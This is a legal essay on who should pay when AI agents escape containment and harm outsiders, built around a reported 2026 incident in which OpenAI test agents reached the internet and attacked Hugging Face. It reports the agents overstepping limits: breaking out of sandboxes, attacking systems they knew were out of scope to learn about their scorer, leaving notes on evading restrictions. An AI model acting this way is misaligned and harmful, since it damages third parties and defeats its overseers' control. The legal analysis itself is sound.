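Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. But few standards exist for containing agents. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the research firm IANS writes that its security experts thought OpenAI's report had left open which controls the industry should adopt. Calo told Axios that negligence is harder to prove while such norms are still emerging.

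However, a developer can't escape liability just because the industry has no custom of taking a precaution. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied the radios that would have let crews hear the forecast. Judge Learned Hand held the owners of the two tugs liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible device.

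A company's own safety policy can also count as evidence. If a developer's policy was to stop any run in which an agent reached the internet, and its staff let one continue, a jury may well hold that against the developer. Courts generally don't treat a broken internal rule as conclusive proof of negligence, because a company with demanding rules would then be worse off than a company with none.

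California's SB 53, passed in 2025, turns some of these policies into legal duties. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act requires similar protocols against model conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Courts often treat breaking a statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Complying with the statute does not guarantee a defence.

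SB 53 would probably do little to prove that OpenAI was careless in July. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A judge could conclude that legislators were not trying to prevent an intrusion as small as this one. A podcast on the incident, *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026), similarly says that state reporting laws probably don't cover the summer's escapes because the harm was too small. SB 53 is more useful as evidence of foreseeability, because it required developers to plan for autonomous cyberattacks months before one happened.

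### Inferring carelessness from what the agent did

Ramakrishnan expects most victims of really bad AI behaviour to find evidence of carelessness if they look long enough. He worries that the search is expensive and its outcome uncertain, which lowers settlements and stops some victims from suing. Expert witnesses are also hard to find, because many people who understand these systems used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

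Ramakrishnan's solution is a "behavioral malfunction" rule. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, the claimant could ask a jury to decide whether the developer was careless on that evidence alone, without expert testimony or internal documents. He offers other definitions of a malfunction, such as behaviour that violates a clear public expectation of safety or the developer's own specific intentions for the model.

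The choice of definition would affect the claims from this summer. OpenAI's agents described their attack as out of scope and carried on, which would have been a crime if a human hacker had done it. In most of Anthropic's cases, Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise, and a human tester who made the same mistake would probably lack the intent required for a crime. The victims in those cases would therefore need one of the other definitions, although they could instead argue that leaving the machines online was careless.

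The rule is modelled on *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but he won because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless. As a modern example, Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

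One traditional version of the doctrine applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control does little to separate careless developers from careful ones. Control does at least rule out other culprits when an agent escapes from an internal test, since the developer chose the model, the machines and the instructions. He prefers the version in the third *Restatement*, which depends on whether this type of accident ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent.

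Whether a jury can reasonably infer carelessness from an escape depends on how many developers are careless and how much more likely their agents are to escape, and nobody has those numbers. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of an escape each year and a careful one has a 2% chance. If half of all developers are careless, they account for about 83% of escapes, and the inference is reasonable. If only one in ten is careless, their share falls to about 36%, and any given escape is more likely to have happened despite the developer's care.

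The malfunction rule would spare the claimant this problem, because the agent's behaviour would be enough to get the case to a jury whatever the percentages were. The rule is therefore more generous than ordinary *res ipsa loquitur* and needs further justification. The best justification is probably that the developer has the records and the expertise, so it can explain what happened much better than the claimant can.

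### A permitted inference or a reversed burden

Ramakrishnan mainly recommends a permitted inference. The judge could not dismiss the claim for lack of evidence that the developer was careless, but the jury could still reject it. If the jurors thought carelessness and bad luck equally likely, the claimant would lose. He also describes a stronger version that reverses the burden of proof. The developer would then have to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care, and the claimant would win if the evidence was evenly balanced.

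The careful developer in the vaccine warehouse example would probably win under both versions, because it could show the jury its precautions and the records of staff watching the agent. If the agent had deleted those records and nobody could establish whether the staff had been watching, the jury could decide either way under a permitted inference, but the owner should win under a reversed burden because the developer couldn't prove that it was careful. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to keep their logs where an agent can't reach them.

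Ramakrishnan acknowledges that if carelessness is easier to prove, claimants have less reason to investigate how a company makes decisions. The bad publicity from what they find may deter companies more than the damages do. But he thinks it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. He also expects claimants to keep looking for serious wrongdoing, because proving it can earn them punitive damages. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, for example, the family alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

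### First escapes and later ones

Suppose an agent escapes by a method nobody had foreseen, before any escape has become public. As under *Rylands*, the unknown method is not a complete defence if the general kind of harm was foreseeable. But a danger that seems remote justifies only cheap precautions. In the warehouse example, the second network cost $500,000 a year and prevented only $200,000 of expected harm, so the developer could reasonably leave it out. The malfunction rule would let the owner take the case to a jury, but the developer would have a good argument that it was not negligent.

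Now suppose that several escapes become public, and they show that the real chance is 10% without the second network and 5% with it. The network would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year at the same cost of $500,000, so a developer that still leaves it out is careless. The claimant could also point to precautions that other companies adopted after the earlier escapes. The restriction on evidence of later improvements would not apply, because those precautions were in place before this accident.

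The July escape was OpenAI's second. OpenAI reports that agents had reached the internet by May 26 through a flaw in the same software service. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. There may have been other warnings. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how to get around internal restrictions. It also quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who told TIME, "Models have broken out of sandboxes before."

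OpenAI says the message board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. This is a weak defence in court because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

A claimant could also use OpenAI's own statements against it, as courts usually allow. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes a summary in which OpenAI wrote "should have". The second wording comes close to admitting carelessness. However, OpenAI added that it was speaking with hindsight, and a jury must judge the staff by what they knew at the time.

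After the disclosures, legal scholars disagreed about whether more care would have prevented the escape. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, sees an ordinary company cutting corners and writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open." Salib, the guest on Frazier and colleagues' podcast, suspects that staff let the May episode pass because agents were trying such things all the time, but he also believes that capable people at OpenAI were working hard to stop their models from doing this. On either account, the escape was foreseeable.

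OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, so other developers have now been warned too. A developer could now plausibly call an escape unforeseeable only if the agent did something like sort invoices and had never shown any ability to break into a computer.

### Extending the duty to data and clean-up costs

Hugging Face could prove carelessness and still recover little, because most of its losses were purely financial. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a "remedial black hole". His second reform would require developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did them. A careless developer would have to pay for the resulting financial or emotional harm.

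In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, which closely resembles the July incident, a model repeatedly enters somebody's online database without destroying anything, and the owner has to spend a lot of money on understanding the threat and guarding against it. Existing tort law offers the owner little. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Ramakrishnan would have courts base a duty of care on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on unauthorised access. The claimant would then have to prove that the developer was careless, but not that anyone at the company intended the intrusion.

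He does not want a general duty to avoid causing financial loss, because it would cover far too many people. A programmer who teaches a teenager to code should not normally have to pay if the teenager later commits fraud online. A developer is much closer to the wrong because it made the agent that committed it. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) gives this some support. In that case, New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible. Their loss was purely financial, but the court emphasised that the bank knew or should have known about the risk he posed.

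Ramakrishnan adds that leading developers have promised governments that they would guard against this sort of behaviour, and that governments might have regulated them sooner without those promises. He admits that this stretches the usual legal principle, because a victim could rarely show that they had personally relied on the promises.

OpenAI never released the research model that led the July attack, so courts would have to apply the duty to internal tests as well as releases. The reasons for the duty seem just as strong for internal tests. Courts would also have to limit who can claim damages, or a single long outage would bring back the worry about unlimited liability.

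For a company like Hugging Face, this reform could matter more than the choice between negligence and strict liability, because the wider duty could cover most of its costs. But a legislature could just as well include data and clean-up costs in a strict liability statute.

### What strict liability would still add

Weil replies that negligence law can't help when an agent escapes despite every known precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that going ahead at all can be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also thinks a developer that defended itself by saying it could not control its model would invite punitive damages.

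This answer holds for a reckless developer but not for one that runs a worthwhile test carefully. Ramakrishnan also quotes Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) that cricket should not be played on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. But the woman hit by the ball lost that case because the risk to her was small. In the warehouse example, a 2% chance of causing $20 million in damage is an expected harm of $400,000 a year. If the test is worth more than that to society, running it is reasonable, and only strict liability would compensate the owner.

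Supporters of strict liability can also point out that outsiders can't see what happened inside the laboratory. Within days of OpenAI's first announcement, other AI executives were publicly demanding more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a long report a month later, but Salib explains on the podcast that developers have no general duty to disclose such incidents. His host, Kevin Frazier, adds that the independent investigation did not cover the management and staffing decisions that let the tests continue. A court hearing a negligence case would most need to examine those decisions.

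American claimants can demand internal documents once a lawsuit is properly under way, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident, according to Axios. But analysing those records is expensive. The independent investigators used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, largely to analyse the agents' transcripts and logs. To do the same, the warehouse owner would have to spend a fifth of the $2 million claim. A permitted inference would let the owner reach trial without that expense, but the owner might still need the analysis to challenge the developer's account. Reversing the burden of proof would shift most of the cost to the developer.

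Weil argued in a 2025 debate published by LawAI, a legal research institute, that liability has the advantage of not requiring people to agree beforehand on how much risk is acceptable. This is truer of strict liability than of negligence, because a jury in a negligence case still has to decide whether the risk the developer took was reasonable. A presumption of fault changes who has to persuade the jury, but the jury still has to decide.

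Suppose 100 escapes each harm a stranger, and the developers were careless in 60 cases and careful in 40. If victims can prove only half of the carelessness, ordinary negligence compensates 30 of them. Permitting courts to infer carelessness might raise that to 45. If the burden were reversed, so that developers had to prove they were careful, nearly all of the 60 would win, and so might another 10 whose developers were careful but kept poor records. Strict liability would compensate all 100, and the victims it would add are mainly the 30 whose developers were careful and can prove it.

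That group is probably small today, because the best-known escapes involved missed alerts or misconfigured networks. It should become a larger share of the total as developers stop making those mistakes. Ramakrishnan would still let careful developers avoid paying, partly because he thinks the chance of a successful defence encourages care when a disaster could bankrupt the company. (Whether it does is a question about incentives, taken up later.)

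## Vicarious liability and product liability as alternatives

Ramakrishnan's reforms would still leave the loss with the warehouse owner if the developer had been careful. Two older rules make even careful defendants pay, and courts don't have to find their business abnormally dangerous. An employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, and a manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a defective product. Courts apply both rules routinely, so judges might find them easier to extend to AI than the rules on wild animals or reservoirs. But vicarious liability normally requires a human wrongdoer, and product liability requires a product that somebody has supplied. OpenAI's July agents were not human, and nobody had supplied them as a product.

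### How employers answer for employees

If a delivery driver on the way to a customer carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue both the driver and the driver's employer for the same loss. The employer can't avoid paying by showing that it chose and trained the driver well. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, controls how the driver does it and is better able to pay. The cyclist has to prove that the driver committed a tort in the course of the job. A company is not normally liable in this way for independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the work.

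An employee who disobeys orders is usually still acting within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus. The company had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because the driver was trying to win passengers for the company.

The exception is for an employee who is off on their own business. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), Baron Parke said that an employer would not be liable for a servant "going on a frolic of his own". More recently, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company.

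### Whether an escape is a frolic

OpenAI's agents resemble the bus driver more than the auditor. If Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning correctly, the agents attacked Hugging Face to find clues about the scorer that would help them do well on tasks OpenAI had set. They knew the attack was out of scope, but the bus driver also disobeyed his printed instructions.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using an agent's logs to decide whether the agent was on a frolic. A court would look for a chain of subgoals and actions connecting the harmful step to the goal that a human had set. If there is one, the agent used unauthorised means to an authorised end, which does not count as a frolic, whereas pursuing a new goal that no human had approved does.

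In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had not authorised the payment, but the agent did this to get him to Davos, so it was not on a frolic. A companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm, when nothing the user asked for leads there, is on a frolic because it has substituted a goal of its own.

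The July attack meets Yao's test for unauthorised means fairly easily, but that does not settle who is vicariously liable. Yao compares a user who only sets a goal to the client of an independent contractor. The user would generally not be liable for the agent's methods, but the developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom might be. OpenAI could not benefit from this comparison because it was both developer and deployer, and it chose the tasks, the tools and the machines.

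A self-propagating agent is harder to classify. It might first copy itself to finish a task, and a year later its copies might still be stealing money to rent computers, with no task left. By then it looks like an employee on a frolic, so vicarious liability would end just as the agent became most dangerous. Yao would release the user in the case of a frolic and make the developer strictly liable for a defective product, but this works only if product liability applies.

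I think the frolic exception makes little sense for software. It exists because an employer should not have to answer for employees' private lives, and because the victim can still sue the employee. An AI agent has no private life and no money, and it is running only because a company built it and somebody started it.

Some American courts have also held employers liable for harm that is a characteristic risk of their operations, even when the employee did not mean to serve the employer. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of the dry dock that held it, and part of the dock sank. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable even though the sailor was not doing anything for the Coast Guard, because damage by sailors returning to their ship was a characteristic risk of Coast Guard operations. When a company tests agents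 that break into computers, unauthorized break-ins are at least as characteristic a risk.

### Counting the agent's act and intent as the company's

All of this assumes that an AI agent can be treated as an employee. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's tort, and a tort is the breach of a legal duty. Software owes no duties and nobody can sue it, so it commits no tort for which an employer could be liable. The commentary to the American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and treats it as an instrument of the person using it. The AI industry's use of the word "agent" doesn't change the software's legal status.

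Some 2026 proposals avoid the objection by leaving out the employee and treating the agent's acts as the company's own. After a German ruling that Google was liable for errors in its AI summaries, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued, in a passage that Willison quotes, that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They pointed out that a company would be liable for the same errors by human writers, and that a different rule for AI would reward the company for replacing those writers with AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses similar language, referring to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face".

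A 2024 decision by a tribunal in British Columbia provides a small precedent. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website, but it also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Treating the chatbot's words as the airline's own therefore did not make the airline strictly liable.

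Under the same approach, a court could hold that when an agent breaks into a computer, its operator has broken in. Many of the relevant laws also require the operator to have acted knowingly or on purpose, so the court would have to establish the operator's state of mind. It could do this by looking at what the humans knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer had known. That suited a program that always responded to the same input in the same way. In the July case, the same test would mean that nobody intended the break-in, because OpenAI's engineers did not want it.

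The alternative is to count the agent's apparent intent as the company's. If an employee wrote that a plan was unethical and then carried it out, a court would readily find that the employee acted knowingly. A court could draw the same conclusion from an agent's reasoning and attribute that knowledge to the company. Ramakrishnan also compares the agent with a human, but only to get a negligence claim to a jury, and the developer can still argue that it was careful. If the agent's intent counts as the company's, being careful is no defence. The careful developer in the warehouse example would have to pay the $2 million, provided the agent had recognised that the warehouse belonged to somebody else.

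This is strict liability for escapes in which the agent seems to have known it was doing something wrong. A court would not have to decide whether AI is ultrahazardous, and the rule would not cover agents that break something by accident. I worry most that it relies so heavily on what agents write down, because a developer could reduce its liability by training a model to leave out the incriminating parts.

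### The LASST lawsuit against OpenAI

A California court may have to consider some of these questions. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit legal group, sued OpenAI's operating company and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's report that this seems to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

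LASST mainly alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using data and of introducing a "computer contaminant".

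"Knowingly" is the difficult requirement, and LASST tries to meet it in two ways. It alleges that the agents themselves knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off the agents' cyber guardrails and to give them tasks they could not solve as intended.

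The allegation about employees looks weak on the public evidence. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court said a wilfully blind defendant believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. OpenAI's responders investigated the June and July alerts and fixed the weaknesses they found, which looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness. A California judge could use a looser definition, but LASST's stronger argument is probably that what the agents knew should count against OpenAI.

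LASST can't sue directly under section 502, because that right belongs to whoever owns or leases the computer or the data. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant challenge a business practice that is unfair or breaks another law. LASST argues that OpenAI's practices are unlawful, and that they are also unfair because OpenAI leaves other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

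A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must itself have lost money or property. Bot Mutiny reports LASST's claim that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had responded to an insurer's policy. OpenAI could argue that explaining AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work. If a judge agrees, the case could end without any decision about agents.

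LASST wants an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents that it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. It does not ask for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not allow it to recover. It cites an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and intrusions into Australian government websites as evidence that another escape is likely. But another escape like July's might not breach an order against *knowing* access unless the agents' knowledge counts as OpenAI's. LASST also asks for an order against unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, which would be broader but much harder to apply.

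The obvious claimant is Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face was not suing. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution records and $100 million worth of computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither.

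OpenAI called the July incident serious and said it had taken several actions in response, but described the lawsuit as "completely without merit". No ruling was public by early December 2026.

Two larger cases followed in November. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, whose lawyers include Whitmer, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. They allege in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He added a public nuisance claim and asked the court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices. Unlike LASST, Bonta does not have to prove a loss of his own, because he sues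 on behalf of the public.

Bonta's argument also depends less on what the agents knew. He describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument concerns human decisions, and much of the same evidence would support a negligence claim. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). None of the three lawsuits seeks compensation for Hugging Face.

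### The bar on blaming the AI

LASST also relies on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code from January 2026. The section bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It preserves every other defence, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame.

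Removing a defence does not create strict liability. A defendant needs a defence only after the claimant has proved everything the relevant rule requires. Suppose the warehouse owner sues the careful developer in California. The developer can't argue that the agent was responsible, but it doesn't need to, because the owner still can't prove negligence.

While AB 316 was before the legislature, the industry group TechNet objected that it risked creating strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in its analysis, *AB 316* (2025), that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed.

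The section has the same limit in LASST's case. Section 502 requires that the defendant acted knowingly, so LASST has to prove that. OpenAI can't use the defence that the agents acted alone, but that doesn't mean OpenAI knew what the agents knew. LASST could reply that "our agents knew, but we didn't" is the forbidden defence in different words. That argument is respectable, but I expect OpenAI to answer that it is pointing to a missing part of LASST's case, not raising a defence.

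Foreseeability could cause more trouble, because the bill's final text expressly allows evidence on it. A developer may still show that nobody could have predicted what its agent did, which is close to saying that the agent acted autonomously. The committee's analysis quotes colleagues who thought the bill would block that argument, but they were discussing an earlier draft.

### Trespass to goods

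The UK Human Rights Blog suggested that trespass to goods might fill some of the gaps left by *Rylands*. This tort covers direct interference with someone else's belongings, and an honest mistake is no defence. Someone who drives off in a stranger's car, thinking it is their own, has still committed a trespass. A human tester who mistook a real company for part of an exercise, as Claude did, could therefore be liable in trespass.

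But the defendant must have intended the act that interfered with the goods or, in England, at least have been careless. In *National Coal Board v Evans* (1951), contractors digging a trench cut an electric cable that the Coal Board's predecessors had laid without telling the landowner. The contractors had no reason to know it was there, and the Court of Appeal held that they had not committed trespass.

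Software can be the means of a trespass if a person directs it at the target. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop sending automated programs to eBay's website, which they visited about 100,000 times a day. Bidder's Edge had sent the programs deliberately, but nobody at OpenAI sent the July agents to Hugging Face.

American law also treats people as intending a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow, but the commentary to the third *Restatement* suggests limiting this to cases where the defendant knows that a particular person, or someone in a small group, will be harmed. Without that limit, a developer that ran ten million tests a year and expected about ten break-ins could appear to intend them, and a builder of skyscrapers would intend the accidents it statistically expects. A trespass claim over an escape therefore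 needs the agent's own intent to count as the company's, just as LASST's claim probably does. In California, *Intel v. Hamidi* would also require Hugging Face to show that the agents damaged its computers or impaired how they worked.

English criminal law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* explains that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is harder to apply if a company was only negligent or reckless in designing, containing or deploying the system. The firm raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system.

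### Three kinds of defect

Product liability avoids the problem of intent because it asks about the condition of the product. American law recognises three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle from a production line. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care, so this is strict liability in the full sense. This category rarely suits AI, because every copy of a model has the same weights and no single copy is faulty in the way the cracked bottle is. A claimant could argue that the whole model departs from what its developer intended, but that would make nearly all misbehaviour a manufacturing defect, and courts usually treat a fault that every unit shares as a matter of design.

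Under the third *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Yao suggests alternatives for agents, such as requiring human approval before an agent does anything irreversible or anything that affects outsiders, and keeping logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The claimant would have to show that such a design was practical and would have prevented the harm, which is very close to proving negligence. The claimant's burden is lighter in California, where, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

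A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning. Strangers harmed by an agent never see the warnings on the deployer's software, but they can argue that a proper warning would have led the deployer to restrict the agent.

Product liability allows claims by people who did not buy the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that a bystander hurt by a defective car had the same protection as its buyer. A business can also claim for physical damage. If an agent that a customer had bought escaped and spoiled the vaccines, the warehouse owner could sue the agent's developer. The owner's lost bookings would be pure economic loss, which product liability generally excludes.

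### Whether a chatbot is a product

American product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service or a form of expression. The most prominent decision the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company that ran a chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had had long conversations with it, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expression.

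The ruling carries limited weight. The company had asked the judge to dismiss the case at the start, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Two months later she refused to let the defendants seek an early appeal, according to the citation in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court has considered the point in that case.

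Product liability should be easier to apply to an escaped agent than to a chatbot. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be. If an escaped agent turns off a refrigerator full of vaccines, they spoil even if nobody relies on anything the agent says.

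### The European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability law, expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. The directive covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it will not apply to harm from models already on the market by then unless someone has since modified them substantially.

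A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This goes well beyond section 1714.46, because it removes both the excuse and the need to prove fault. The manufacturer also stays fully liable even if an outsider contributed to the damage, for example by exploiting a weakness in the product. A defendant in the same position under *Rylands* might escape liability by blaming a stranger.

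Manufacturers do have defences. A developer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that someone supplies outside a commercial activity. It is unclear how that exclusion will apply to companies that publish open-weight models free of charge but make money from related services. (The directive's rules on disclosing evidence and presuming a defect belong with the tracing of harms.)

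The directive is narrowest in who may claim and for what. Only natural persons, not companies, can recover. They can claim for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for professional purposes.

Suppose a developer sells an agent in France in 2027 and it escapes from a customer's control. It wipes a self-employed photographer's laptop and burns out the battery. Under the directive, she can claim for the laptop, because she uses it at home as well as for work, and for her family pictures, but not for the wedding photos she took for a client. If the agent also shuts down a hospital's computers and this injures a patient, the patient can claim, but the hospital can't recover the cost of rebuilding its network.

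Businesses have to rely on each country's law, which usually requires fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Agents that nobody sold

A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore lose a claim under the directive even if it had bought the agents from OpenAI. It could sue under American law, but it could not recover most of its losses, because they were financial.

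The July agents raise a further problem for product liability, because OpenAI was running them in its own tests. American product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. It covers free samples and rented cars, but a machine that a factory builds for its own use has not been distributed. OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part were not the ones it supplied to customers.

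The European wording leaves a little more room because it also covers a product that a company puts into service, which means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity if the company has not already placed it on the market. A claimant could argue that a developer testing an unreleased model in Dublin has used it commercially. The developer would reply that testing comes before putting a product into service. Even if the claimant won that argument, it would not help against a test in California, because the first use would be outside the EU.

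This gap also undermines Yao's solution for frolics, because product liability would not cover an unreleased agent that abandons its goal during an internal test. The stranger would again have to prove negligence, against a company that was running the model with fewer safeguards than it would put on a product it sold.

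## Whether the developer or the deployer should pay

OpenAI was both developer and deployer in July 2026, so Hugging Face would not have to choose between them. But most agents are run by a company that rents access to another company's model, then gives it a task and some passwords. If the agent escapes and harms a stranger, the law could make the developer pay, because it shaped the model's behaviour, or the deployer, because it chose the task, the permissions and the monitoring. The law could also let the stranger sue both, or a legislature could decide in advance which one is liable, as it does for nuclear plants.

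Lior explained in Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025) that most disputes over AI injuries settle before a judge decides them, so there is no consensus yet on who should bear responsibility.

### Who could prevent an escape most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American judge and legal scholar, proposed putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. This test compares the parties with each other, unlike the Learned Hand formula.

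Suppose 1,000 businesses rent the same agent. The developer could spend $2 million a year, or $2,000 per customer, on a monitor that spots break-ins. Customers could get the same protection by watching the agent themselves, but it would cost each of them $50,000. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, because it does the work once for everybody. Now suppose one customer gives its agent the password to some refrigeration controls, although the agent only needs to read the temperature. Withholding the password costs nothing, and the developer can't know that the agent doesn't need it.

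Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that the cheapest cost avoider test favours making the companies that provide agents liable, because users may be unable to detect or fix a dangerous defect. The Cato Institute thinks AI providers are unlikely to be the cheapest cost avoiders when users break securities laws. Both views can be right, because a trader can choose not to commit fraud, while a customer whose agent starts hacking in the middle of an innocent task may not know that anything is wrong.

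The test works badly when both parties can help prevent an escape. If the developer's monitor catches half of all attempted break-ins and tighter permissions set by the deployer would stop half of the rest, both precautions may be worth having. Putting the whole loss on one party gives the other less reason to take precautions.

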